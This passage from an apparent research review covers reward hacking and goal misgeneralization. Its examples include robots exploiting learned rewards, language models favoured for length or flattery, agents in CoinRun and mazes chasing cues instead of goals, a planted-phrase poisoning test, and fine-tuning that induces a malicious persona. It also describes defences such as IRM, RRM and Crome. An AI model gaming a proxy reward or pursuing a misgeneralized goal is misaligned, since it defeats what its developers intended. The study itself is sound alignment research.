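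In the Reacher recordings, joint speed was slightly correlated with reward, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The arm then folded up and earned a high score by spinning much faster than it ever had in the recordings. In the Feeding recordings, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, and the reward model learned to use the signed difference between the spoon's and mouth's positions instead of the distance between them. The two agree in front of the face, but the signed difference keeps improving after the spoon has passed the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

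#### Which conditions make it worse

Removing irrelevant features from the reward model's input generally improved behaviour. In Reacher, performance fell almost linearly with the number of irrelevant features left in. Removing them did not help in Feeding, because the model had wrongly used a feature that does affect the true reward, the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Selecting the variables that cause reward, as Zhang and colleagues do, would not correct this mistake.

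In another Feeding experiment, the success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model couldn't observe a relevant feature, the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food, so only the reward model needed to observe it.

Tien and colleagues then simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller. One made more mistakes on close pairs, but still got fewer than 3% of them wrong. Another gave less weight to the early part of a trajectory, a third skipped pairs where both trajectories were poor, and the fourth chose wrongly 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high in every case, but behaviour became much worse. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than models that were trained on less data and reached 98.5%.

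Larger networks did not reliably help either. Only Feeding, with the largest dataset, improved steadily as the reward model grew. Tien and colleagues investigated this with EPIC, which measures the distance between two reward functions and is 0 when they are equivalent. The table gives each model's distance from the true reward on two sets of states. The first two rows and the last two come from separate experiments.

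| Reward model | States in the recordings | States reached by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

In both comparisons, the model that predicted the true reward more accurately on the recordings was less accurate in the states the agent visited. A developer who judged the models only by the recordings would have picked the wrong one each time.

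Two attempted fixes failed. One penalized the agent for leaving the range of the recordings, but this gave it another imperfect score to exploit and made behaviour worse. The other added, over 50 rounds, comparisons involving the agent's latest behaviour, but the reward was still misidentified. More data, larger networks and perfect labels did not solve the problem in Itch Scratching either, though performance improved drastically once the input included an explicit signal for a successful scratch. HalfCheetah, a simulated runner whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, was an exception. With 7,140 or more pairs, its learned reward roughly matched the true one.

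### Why a cue can improve predictions

A reward model can depend on a cue even when its training contains no mistakes. Suppose a model must predict the quality of written answers, where true quality has a variance of 1. The model observes true quality with noise of variance 1. It also observes the answer's length, which equals true quality plus noise of variance 0.25. Length doesn't affect quality.

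Least squares weights each signal by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its noise. The precisions are 1 for observed quality and 4 for length, and the spread of true quality contributes another 1, for a total of 6. The best prediction is therefore

$$\hat r = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{observed quality}) + \tfrac{4}{6}\,(\text{length})$$

If all the variables are normally distributed, this model ranks 87% of answer pairs correctly. A model that ignores length ranks 75% correctly, so the model that uses length scores higher on a test of similar answers.

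A policy trained on this reward can earn 2 points by adding 3 units of length without improving the answer, but only 0.5 points by raising quality by 3 units at the same length. If the policy's answers vary in length as much as before, but length is no longer related to quality, the reward model's accuracy drops to 57%, while the model that ignores length still gets 75%.

More data of this kind would leave the weights at 1/6 and 4/6. Measuring quality with a noise variance of 0.01 instead of 1 would lower the weight on length to about 0.04.

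*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar simulation, where a hidden factor raises both quality and length but people's preferences depend only on quality. Ordinary regression gave length a weight of about 0.53. Statistically removing the influence of length from the other variables before the regression brought this weight close to zero, but this remedy requires knowing that length is the spurious cue.

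### Rewards that the data cannot tell apart

Even unlimited data may be consistent with several reward functions. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to a reward would leave each kind of data exactly the same. It describes the data as "invariant" to these changes and the reward as only partially identifiable.

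For methods such as ICP and IRM, invariance means that a predictor remains correct when the environment changes, which is desirable. Skalse and colleagues use the word differently. They keep the environment fixed and change the reward function, and invariance means that the data don't reveal the change, which limits what anyone can learn from those data.

One such change is potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to every state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Suppose the dishwashing robot earns 1 for washing dirty dishes, which then stay clean forever. Let $\Phi$ be 0 for *dirty* and 5 for *clean*, with $\gamma = 0.99$. With shaping, washing earns $1 + 0.99 \times 5 = 5.95$, and every later step earns $0.99 \times 5 - 5 = -0.05$. After discounting, these losses add up to −4.95, so the return is still 1, and the best policy is the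 same.

A second change redistributes reward between the possible outcomes of an action. If an action leads to two equally likely states and earns 1 in either case, changing these rewards to 100 and −98 leaves the average at 1. An expert who maximizes expected return behaves the same way under both reward functions.

The table summarizes several of Skalse and colleagues' results. "Noisy" comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. The last column refers to optimal policies in the same environment, for the states an agent can reach.

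| Data | Changes that the data cannot detect | Same optimal policies? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy, with all equally good actions | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| The policy of an expert who makes costly mistakes less often | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ for every starting state; rewards for unreachable transitions | Yes |
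| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of trajectory fragments | Multiplying every reward by a positive number; rewards for impossible transitions; in some environments, any change that keeps rewards in the same order and zero at zero | Not always |

Error-free comparisons reveal less than noisy ones because how often a person errs shows how large the gap in reward is. If someone picks the better option 88% of the time, the gap is 2, but a person who never errs shows only which option is better. Suppose each episode is one choice between a certain reward of 1 and an even chance of 3 or 0. The gamble is better because it averages 1.5. If the 3 were 1.5 instead, the three outcomes would keep the same order, but the gamble would average 0.75 and the certain reward would be better.

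These results describe the best case, with unlimited data from people who choose exactly as the model assumes. In Feeding, comparisons of every possible trajectory would have distinguished the signed difference from the true distance, because some trajectories would have put the spoon behind the head. The actual recordings covered too few situations to distinguish the two.

#### Why a learned reward may not transfer

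A reward that is good enough in one environment can fail in another. If the probabilities in the redistribution example change from 50% each to 60% and 40%, the action's average reward under the altered version becomes $0.6 \times 100 - 0.4 \times 98 = 20.8$, when it should still be 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if redistribution can't be detected from the data, every action whose transition probabilities change could have any expected reward. This result applies to demonstrations from optimal experts and from the imperfect ones in the table. The proof requires a reward that may depend on the next state, because redistribution is impossible if the reward can depend only on the current state and action.

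Noisy preference comparisons between trajectory fragments can distinguish reward functions that differ by redistribution, but they give no information about rewards for transitions that were impossible in training and become possible later. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity about the reward function.

### Making a reward invariant across demonstrators

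Varied data can also expose an unreliable cue. In the length example, suppose a second collection of answers has the same spread of true quality, but length tracks it with a noise variance of 4. The best weights change from 0.17 for observed quality and 0.67 for length to 0.44 and 0.11. A model that uses only observed quality has a best weight of 0.5 in both collections, so it satisfies IRM's condition.

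Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, apply this idea to IRL by treating each expert as an environment. They assume that the experts share a goal but have individual preferences about how to reach it. Pooling the demonstrations can turn the preferences of whoever supplied the most data into part of the learned reward. To prevent this, they add the IRM penalty, which for maximum-entropy IRL becomes

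$$\left\| \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_e}[\varphi(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\varphi(\tau)] \right\|^2$$

The first term is the average of the features $\varphi$ in expert $e$'s demonstrations, and the second is their average under the learned reward. Suppose one expert always reaches the goal through the left corridor and another always uses the right one. If the model uses each corridor half the time under the learned reward, the feature "used the left corridor" has a penalty of 0.25 for each expert. The feature "reached the goal" has no penalty, because its average is 1 for both experts and for the model. The network that produces the features is trained with this penalty, which pushes it towards the goal feature and away from the corridor feature.

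In a grid world where three groups of experts took different routes, the ordinary method learned a reward that overfitted the demonstrated paths. The penalized reward reflected the different routes and gave a more useful signal, although Ovinnikov and colleagues judged this by inspecting maps of the rewards.

They also tested the penalty on simulated robots using AIRL, which learns a reward by training a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's. They then changed the robots' body mass and trained new policies on the learned rewards. The table shows the true returns for four of the five robots, averaged over five training seeds. The smoothness penalty limits how abruptly the reward can change and doesn't use information about the experts.

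| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The smoothness penalty accounts for most of the improvement on the first three robots, so much of the gain there may come from restricting the reward model in general. The invariance penalty has a large advantage only on Humanoid. The experts were also less diverse than those the theory describes, since their differences came from random noise added to the actions of pretrained policies. Ovinnikov and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty separately for each robot and consider the lack of an automatic way to do this the method's main limitation.

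The method requires a record of which expert gave each demonstration, but not a list of misleading features. If every expert washed dishes only with the lamp on, "lamp on" would have the same average for all of them, and the penalty would not remove it.

### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. If the reward model has learned that longer answers are better, the language model can raise its score by writing more. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) report in *RRM* that the preferred answer was the longer one in about 60% of the pairs in their training data.

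Training can directly target a cue that the designer already knows. ODIN, an earlier method that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, learns separate rewards for quality and length, and keeps the quality reward from tracking length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes causal rewards as another approach, which penalizes dependence on spurious factors that the designer has to list in advance. Neither method protects against cues that the designer did not anticipate.

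#### Borrowing answers from other prompts

RRM doesn't require anyone to identify the misleading cue in advance. It adds training pairs that include answers written for other prompts. It labels an answer written for the prompt as better than one that wasn't, and labels two answers written for other prompts as a tie. A short answer on the right topic therefore beats a long, nicely formatted one on the wrong topic, which teaches the reward model that length and formatting alone don't make an answer good. The method assumes that artifacts such as length don't depend on the prompt, and that even the rejected answer to a prompt is better than an answer to a different prompt.

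Liu and colleagues started with 700,000 pairs and added only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model had judged badly, for a total of 2.4 million. They then used each reward model to rank answers for training a language model. Win rates are against GPT-4 and adjusted for length, and MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10.

| Reward model | Adjusted win rate | Average length in characters | MT-Bench |
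|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.3% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 1,723 | 8.31 |

RRM did about as well as ODIN without explicit information about length. On RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, it raised accuracy from 80.6% to 84.2%, although accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. In another test, Liu and colleagues put the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" in front of 10% of the preferred answers in the training data. When the reward models were used to choose the best of several answers, RRM was less likely than the ordinary model to pick answers with this phrase. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that adding answers from other prompts is effective, and notes that combining several reward models can slow the exploitation of their errors but doesn't prevent it.

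A model trained on the new pairs could still use length. It could check whether each answer is on topic and, if both are, prefer the longer one. This rule would label all the added pairs correctly and still benefit from length on the original ones. The shorter answers in the experiment suggest that training doesn't fully settle on this rule, but this isn't guaranteed.

Flattery is harder to handle because it depends on the prompt. An answer that agrees with the user's stated opinion is flattering only in reply to that user, so an answer borrowed from another conversation won't flatter them in the same way. RRM's rule would then favour the flattering answer over the borrowed one.

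#### Telling the model what quality is

Srivastava and colleagues' method, Crome, starts from the causes of quality instead of the cues. A language model lists attributes that should matter, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse, which produces pairs with a known winner. To discourage reliance on everything else, Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated question and labels them as ties. For a difference $\Delta$ between the two scores, the loss on a tie is

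$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta) + \log \sigma(-\Delta)\big], \qquad \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}}$$

This is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Crome includes the unrelated questions because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. Adding missing facts to an answer also makes it longer, so the rewritten pairs alone could teach a preference for length. When the same two answers are paired with a question that neither addresses, the longer one is no longer preferred. Crome's theoretical guarantee does not cover this problem, because it assumes that changing a cause of quality never changes a spurious attribute. The objection to RRM also applies here, since a model could learn to ignore length when both answers are off topic but still favor it otherwise.

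With Gemma-2-9B as the reward model, Crome reached 87.8% on RewardBench, compared with 82.5% for RRM and 81.2% for ordinary training. The largest gain was on safety questions. Srivastava and colleagues also used reWordBench, which changes the wording or format of the inputs without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding odd punctuation or irrelevant code. Crome did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy was still 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, only slightly better than RRM's drop of 21.5%.

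Crome doesn't need a list of cues, but it relies on a language model to identify what makes an answer good. If that model treats flattery as helpfulness, a reward model trained on its rewrites can learn the same mistake. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with the weaker Gemma-3-27B, Crome scored 67.9% on reWordBench, compared with 64.7% for RRM and 60.0% for ordinary training. Crome therefore doesn't depend on one particular language model. However, Gemma-3-27B is larger than the reward model it helps to train, so some of the gain could come from the larger model's knowledge.

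*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) changes the reward model's internal representation instead of its training pairs. Its method, CausalRM, separates features that should affect the reward from those that should not. On preferred answers to math problems, the average reward was nearly constant across answer lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03. The paper reports that CausalRM was substantially less sensitive to length and flattery than strong baselines. A reward that doesn't change with length is correct only if the longer solutions were no better than the shorter ones, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

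## Why invariance cannot separate a goal from a perfectly correlated cue

An algorithm can only learn that a cue is unreliable from cases where the cue fails. For instance, the penalty that Ovinnikov and colleagues place on differences between experts can't remove the influence of a lamp that every expert kept on. The same limit applies to anything an algorithm can compute from an agent's behaviour in training.

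### Two policies that no training score can tell apart

Write $g(o)$ for the part of an observation $o$ that shows the intended goal, $c(o)$ for the cue and $z(o)$ for everything else. In CoinRun, $g$ could be the direction of the coin and $c$ the direction of the end of the level. Now take one rule $h$ for choosing actions and build two policies from it:

$$\pi_g(a \mid o) = h\big(a \mid g(o), z(o)\big), \qquad \pi_c(a \mid o) = h\big(a \mid c(o), z(o)\big)$$

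Suppose that $g(o) = c(o)$ in every observation that either policy can reach in any training environment. Both policies face the same first observations and choose each action with the same probability. The environment responds only to the action, so the next observations are equally likely under both policies, and so on to the end of the episode. In every training environment $e$, each episode $\tau$ therefore has the same probability under both:

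$$p_e(\tau \mid \pi_g) = p_e(\tau \mid \pi_c)$$

Any criterion computed from these probabilities gives both policies the same score, whether it is the average return, the variance of returns between environments or the error of a model fitted to the episodes. This holds even if the reward function is exactly what the designer wants.

In the dishwashing example, suppose that the lamp is on exactly when the dishes are dirty, that each episode is a single decision, and that washing clean dishes now costs 1. Training shows the robot dirty dishes under a lit lamp and clean dishes under an unlit one, equally often. It never shows dirty dishes with the lamp off or clean dishes with the lamp on, so the robot can treat those cases in any way without losing reward. Four rules are optimal in training, but they differ in a new kitchen where all four combinations are equally common:

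| The robot washes when | Average reward in training | Average reward in the new kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| The dishes are dirty | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The lamp is on | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are true | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Either is true | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Exploration helps only if some action separates the goal from the cue. A robot that could switch the lamp off would soon find that dirty dishes still earn a reward, but an agent in CoinRun cannot move the coin.

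The argument shows only that training scores are no reason to prefer the goal over the cue. It doesn't predict that an agent will learn the cue. It also doesn't cover information from outside the agent's behaviour. For example, a designer who covers the lamp in every image adds knowledge that isn't in the data. A penalty on large weights can also favour one rule over another, but it favours the rule that the network can represent with smaller weights, which may not be the intended one.

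### How ICP and IRM respond to such a cue

Suppose we use ICP to find what causes the reward for washing. The dirt alone and the lamp alone each predict this reward equally well in every kitchen, so both sets pass the test. They have no variable in common, so ICP returns no causes. Its guarantee still holds, because it has returned no false cause. If dishes are dirty more often in some kitchens than in others, the empty set fails the test, which shows that something in the observation matters but not whether it is the dirt or the lamp. An agent can't leave this question open, because it has to act.

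A representation that keeps only the dirt and one that keeps only the lamp pass the same numbers to the predictor in every training example. The errors, the best predictor, and the IRM penalty are therefore the same for both, so IRM accepts either one rather than rejecting both. An adversarial classifier trained to identify the kitchen from the representation also receives the same input in both cases.

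Adding more kitchens does not separate the goal from the cue if the lamp tracks the dirt in all of them. Langosco and colleagues trained most of their agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, but the coin was at the end of every standard CoinRun level.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, prove a related result for linear models with Gaussian noise. In their model, the target $Y$ depends on some invariant features, and the misleading features in environment $e$ are

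$$X_{\text{sp}} = \mu_e Y + \text{noise}.$$

If $\mu_e$ is the same in every environment, no amount of data identifies the invariant features. Because of the noise, this happens even when the cue is imperfect, as long as it is equally informative in every environment.

### Imperfect and varying correlations

Suppose the robot has a poor camera that identifies dirty dishes correctly 75% of the time, while the lamp is right 90% of the time in both training kitchens. Dishes are dirty half the time, and the camera's errors are independent of the lamp's. When the two disagree, the lamp is right three times out of four, so the best rule in both kitchens is to follow the lamp. This rule is invariant across the two kitchens, so an invariance requirement does not rule it out. In a new kitchen where the lamp is right only 10% of the time, the robot would be wrong 90% of the time.

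Now suppose the lamp is right 90% of the time in one kitchen and 70% in the other. On the pooled data it is right 80% of the time, so ordinary training still produces a model that relies on it. But a lit lamp means a 90% chance of dirty dishes in one kitchen and a 70% chance in the other, so a representation that uses the lamp violates IRM's constraint. The camera is right 75% of the time in both kitchens, so a representation that keeps only the camera's reading satisfies the constraint.

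This works only if the constraint applies to predictions. If an agent sees only the lamp, its best rule in both kitchens is to wash when the lamp is on, so a constraint on actions alone, like that of IPO, would allow that rule. It would rule out the lamp only if the lamp were wrong more than half the time in at least one kitchen.

| Correlation between cue and goal | Ordinary training | Requiring invariance |
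|---|---|---|
| Perfect in every environment | Goal and cue earn the same return, so the data don't decide | Both satisfy the requirement, or the method abstains |
| Imperfect but equally strong in every environment | Can learn the goal if the agent observes it clearly; otherwise also uses the cue | Adds nothing, because the cue is equally useful everywhere |
| Varies between environments | Uses the cue as far as its average reliability justifies, unless the goal is clearly visible | Can exclude the cue |

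With a perfect camera, a robot that followed the lamp would lose reward whenever the lamp and camera disagreed, so ordinary training could teach it the goal without any invariance requirement. But if the lamp fails only once in 1,000 decisions, the robot loses very little reward by following it, so training does little to change that behavior.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text classification, describes variation in the spurious correlation as crucial to the method's success and builds its training environments so that the correlation varies. With such variation, IRM can generalize well beyond the training environments. Arjovsky and colleagues compare IRM with robust training, which optimizes for the worst training environment, in a regression example with a cause and an effect of the target. Robust training produces predictors that work between the two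 noise levels seen in training, while IRM produces predictors that work at every noise level.

But the variation has to expose every misleading feature. Zhou and colleagues give one sufficient condition, which requires more environments than misleading dimensions. With 20 features, 4 of them invariant, that means at least 17 environments, although fewer can be enough if the misleading features have a simpler structure. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that with too few environments, a predictor can satisfy IRM's constraint while using only misleading features, and can outperform the best invariant predictor wherever those features are informative enough. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that IRM with a linear predictor can fail even with infinitely many training environments.

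Zhou and colleagues also measured how much the variation matters. On synthetic data, increasing it raised the share of invariant features correctly identified from 20%, about what random selection would achieve, to 100%. They then used handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label. When the correlation was the same in all training environments, accuracy on the worst-performing group was 54% for ordinary training and 61% for IRM. When the correlation varied strongly, these figures rose to 76% and 84%, a much larger gain than IRM gave over ordinary training. IRM's advantage was almost the same in both cases, so at least the 7 points it gained without variation must come from some other effect of the penalty.

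### Goals and cues in four games

Langosco and colleagues provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. They trained PPO agents on modified Procgen games. In each game, they changed the test levels so that a likely cue no longer matched the goal.

CoinRun contains several cues that coincide with the coin, including the wall at the end of the level and the direction right. To separate these two, the researchers replaced the solid wall with one that the character could pass through. The agent ran through the wall and kept going right all 114 times it reached it, whereas an agent seeking the wall should have stopped there or come back. The critic, however, assigned the highest value to states just in front of the wall. Across 950 images from different stages of the levels, a visible coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates. The actor had learned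 to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, two cues that always coincide in normal levels.

Even after training with the coin always at the end, the agent did not ignore the coin completely. It missed the coin less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible.

In the first of two maze experiments, a simulated mouse had to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese appeared elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. Other agents then trained with the cheese at random positions inside a region around that corner. They generalized better as the region grew, but kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. An agent can therefore keep relying on an imperfect cue even when doing so sometimes reduces its reward.

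In the second maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line at a random position, so it could identify the goal by color or shape but not by location. In testing, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether choosing the gem is a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward fits "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" equally well.

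In the last game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and every chest required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In testing, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it could use only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the keys displayed in its inventory. Collecting keys was an imperfect cue for reward in training, because a key earned nothing unless the agent used it to open a chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to pursue keys partly because keys are more frequent than rewards.

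#### What the formal definition can detect

Their definition of goal misgeneralization, outlined earlier, compares how well two mixtures explain an episode $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $R$ is a possible reward function, $d$ is a policy with no particular goal, and the weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. The researchers checked the definition on artificial episodes in a 20 × 20 grid. In the table, a lower number means a better explanation.

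| Behaviour | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of having a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal at its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves randomly away from a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison shows that the random behaviour is a loss of capability, but only the reward distinguishes an agent with the wrong goal from one with the right goal. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define how low the reward must be for a failure to count as goal misgeneralization.

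The same mixtures show why watching an agent in training can't reveal its goal. For a reward $R_g$ based on the goal and a reward $R_c$ based on the cue, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{\eta(R_g \mid \tau)}{\eta(R_c \mid \tau)} = \frac{p(\tau \mid R_g)}{p(\tau \mid R_c)} \cdot \frac{\eta(R_g)}{\eta(R_c)}$$

If both rewards explain every training episode equally well, the middle fraction is 1, so an observer who starts 80% sure that the agent wants the coin will still be 80% sure after a million successful episodes.

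#### Whether invariant predictors would have helped

Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help a model find the true cause of its reward. This can't work on the levels they used for CoinRun or the fixed-corner maze, because the cue matches the goal in all of them. It can't work on the yellow line either, since every line was yellow. In the key game, the ratio of chests to keys was the same throughout training, so dividing the levels into groups would reveal no change in how useful keys are.

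Training on diverse environments can help separate the goal from the cue if the cue's reliability differs between environments. For example, one set of mazes could place the cheese close to the corner and another could place it almost anywhere. Moving some of the coins, or choosing training levels by the agent's regret as in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), also changes the training data so that the cue and the goal are no longer perfectly correlated.

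### What decides when the data do not

Langosco and colleagues conclude that misgeneralization is unavoidable in the CoinRun and maze experiments if the algorithm's inductive biases don't match the designer's intention. An inductive bias is a tendency to learn one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. This tendency can come from the network's architecture, how the network receives its input, its initial weights or earlier training. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to favour cues that are easier to detect or occur more often than the reward.

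Experiments with image classifiers support the idea that networks favour some cues over others. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) trained three kinds of network on images where several cues predicted the label equally well. All three had similar preferences, and colour was a strong cue.

The preference for the yellow gem is harder to explain than this pattern suggests. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) noticed in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* that reducing the image to the agent's resolution made lines invisible about half the time, but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a smaller maze without this flaw and trained over 1,000 agents. In the first experiment, 100 agents differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the training levels. Most of them still preferred a yellow gem to a red line, but several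 had no preference and were just as capable.

When the red line became green, many agents preferred the line to the gem, while others still chose the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how computers store colour. A yellow pixel has high values in the red and green channels and none in the blue one, so an agent can detect a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. Only an agent that relies on the green channel can easily detect a green line. On black backgrounds, agents' choices between a green and a red line explained 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. Among another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable, so a designer who tested just a few of them would probably have missed it.

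### Preferences after one or two stages of training

Training history can also create a bias. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in 8 × 8 mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 trained on one object and 96 then trained on a second. They tested each agent in 276 environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, including objects with a colour or shape that never appeared in training.

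The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the Bradley-Terry model, described earlier for human preferences, to turn differences in score into choice probabilities. They fitted the scores to three-quarters of each agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. Across a larger set of nearly 300 agents, the scores identified the object that the agent chose more often in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Nothing in training required such consistency. Because the scores are fitted to an agent's own choices, a designer could not use them to predict the agent's goal before testing it.

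For that purpose, Brown and Young built a model that uses only the training history. It simulates how the value of each colour and shape changes as the agent trains. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on object $g$, the predicted value of another object $x$ relative to $g$ is

$$\frac{V(x)}{V(g)} = \frac{x^\top M g}{g^\top M g}$$

Here $x$ and $g$ are lists of zeros and ones that mark each object's colour and shape, and $M$ is a fitted table of how strongly training on one feature raises the value of another. The diagonal entries of $M$ are 8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond. According to the formula, after training on a red cross, a blue cross has 63% of the trained object's value and a red plus has 29%, so shape matters more. After training on a red diamond, a blue diamond has 42% and a red plus has 73%, so colour matters more.

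Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour did, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Black had the weakest influence of any feature, probably because the maze walls were also black.

The history-based model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases when it also accounted for episodes where the agent reached neither object, and in 79.0% when it covered only the choice between the two. Both figures come from the data used to fit the model. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.3% and 71.7%, so earlier stages affected behaviour. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two stages shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and it learned less about the new one. For example, after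 training on a red diamond, training on a red cross mostly strengthened the preference for red.

These results seem to contradict the earlier maze, where agents preferred colour to shape. The experiments differ in several ways, including the network, the shapes and the colours. Yellow occupies two colour channels, while Brown and Young's red, blue and green occupy one each. Their red diamond also shows that the result can depend on the particular features. No experiment has tested these differences one at a time, so it isn't safe to assume that agents generally prefer colour to shape, or the reverse. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one seed, so their results don't show how often retraining an agent would change its preference.

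### Tests with language models

No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have kept a goal and a cue perfectly correlated throughout a language-model agent's reinforcement learning and then separated them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin game as its example of goal misgeneralization.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a possible example of an agent following a cue that was correlated with its goal in training. The agent moved through a grid that contained a useless key and picked up the key in 17% of runs. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The experiment did not control that training, so it can't show whether key and goal had ever coincided perfectly.

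Supervised training of a chat model provides a clearer case. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on the same conversations, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences fit a liking for either affordable products or American ones. Before fine-tuning, one copy had trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by support for America. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American political positions. The effect was weaker without the cheese conversations, so the full effect depended on both the ambiguous data and the earlier explanation.

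Fine-tuning data can also be unintentionally ambiguous. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers a model that learns to write vulnerable code from examples that all suggest a malicious author. The coding task and the malicious persona are statistically indistinguishable in these data, and the model can adopt the persona on unrelated prompts.

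Training a model on documents before fine-tuning does not reliably settle such ambiguities. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) found that the documents' effect generalized inconsistently to rules left out of fine-tuning and shrank when the documents described those rules without demonstrating them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of training on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later reasoning training. In Brown and Young's mazes, by contrast, early goals survived a second stage of training. The later training probably affects how long an early bias lasts, and it differed greatly between these experiments.

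## Ways to break the correlation between goal and cue

Training scores can't distinguish a goal from a cue that always accompanies it, so a designer has to change the training data or add information from elsewhere. In CoinRun, the simplest change is to move the coin in a few levels. When Langosco and colleagues placed it at random in 2% of training levels, their agents became much better at getting the coin wherever it was. Randomising its position in a larger share of levels helped further.

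A share this small isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues found that agents in two similar games kept pursuing the cue until about 10% of training levels separated it from the goal. They explain why this can happen and test a method that needs far fewer such levels.

### Why rare counterexamples can fail

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level distinguishing if some policy optimal for the cue falls short of the best return for the intended goal by more than a constant $C$. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the cue is also optimal for the goal. For example, a maze in which a mouse has to reach cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing when the cue is the corner, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese.

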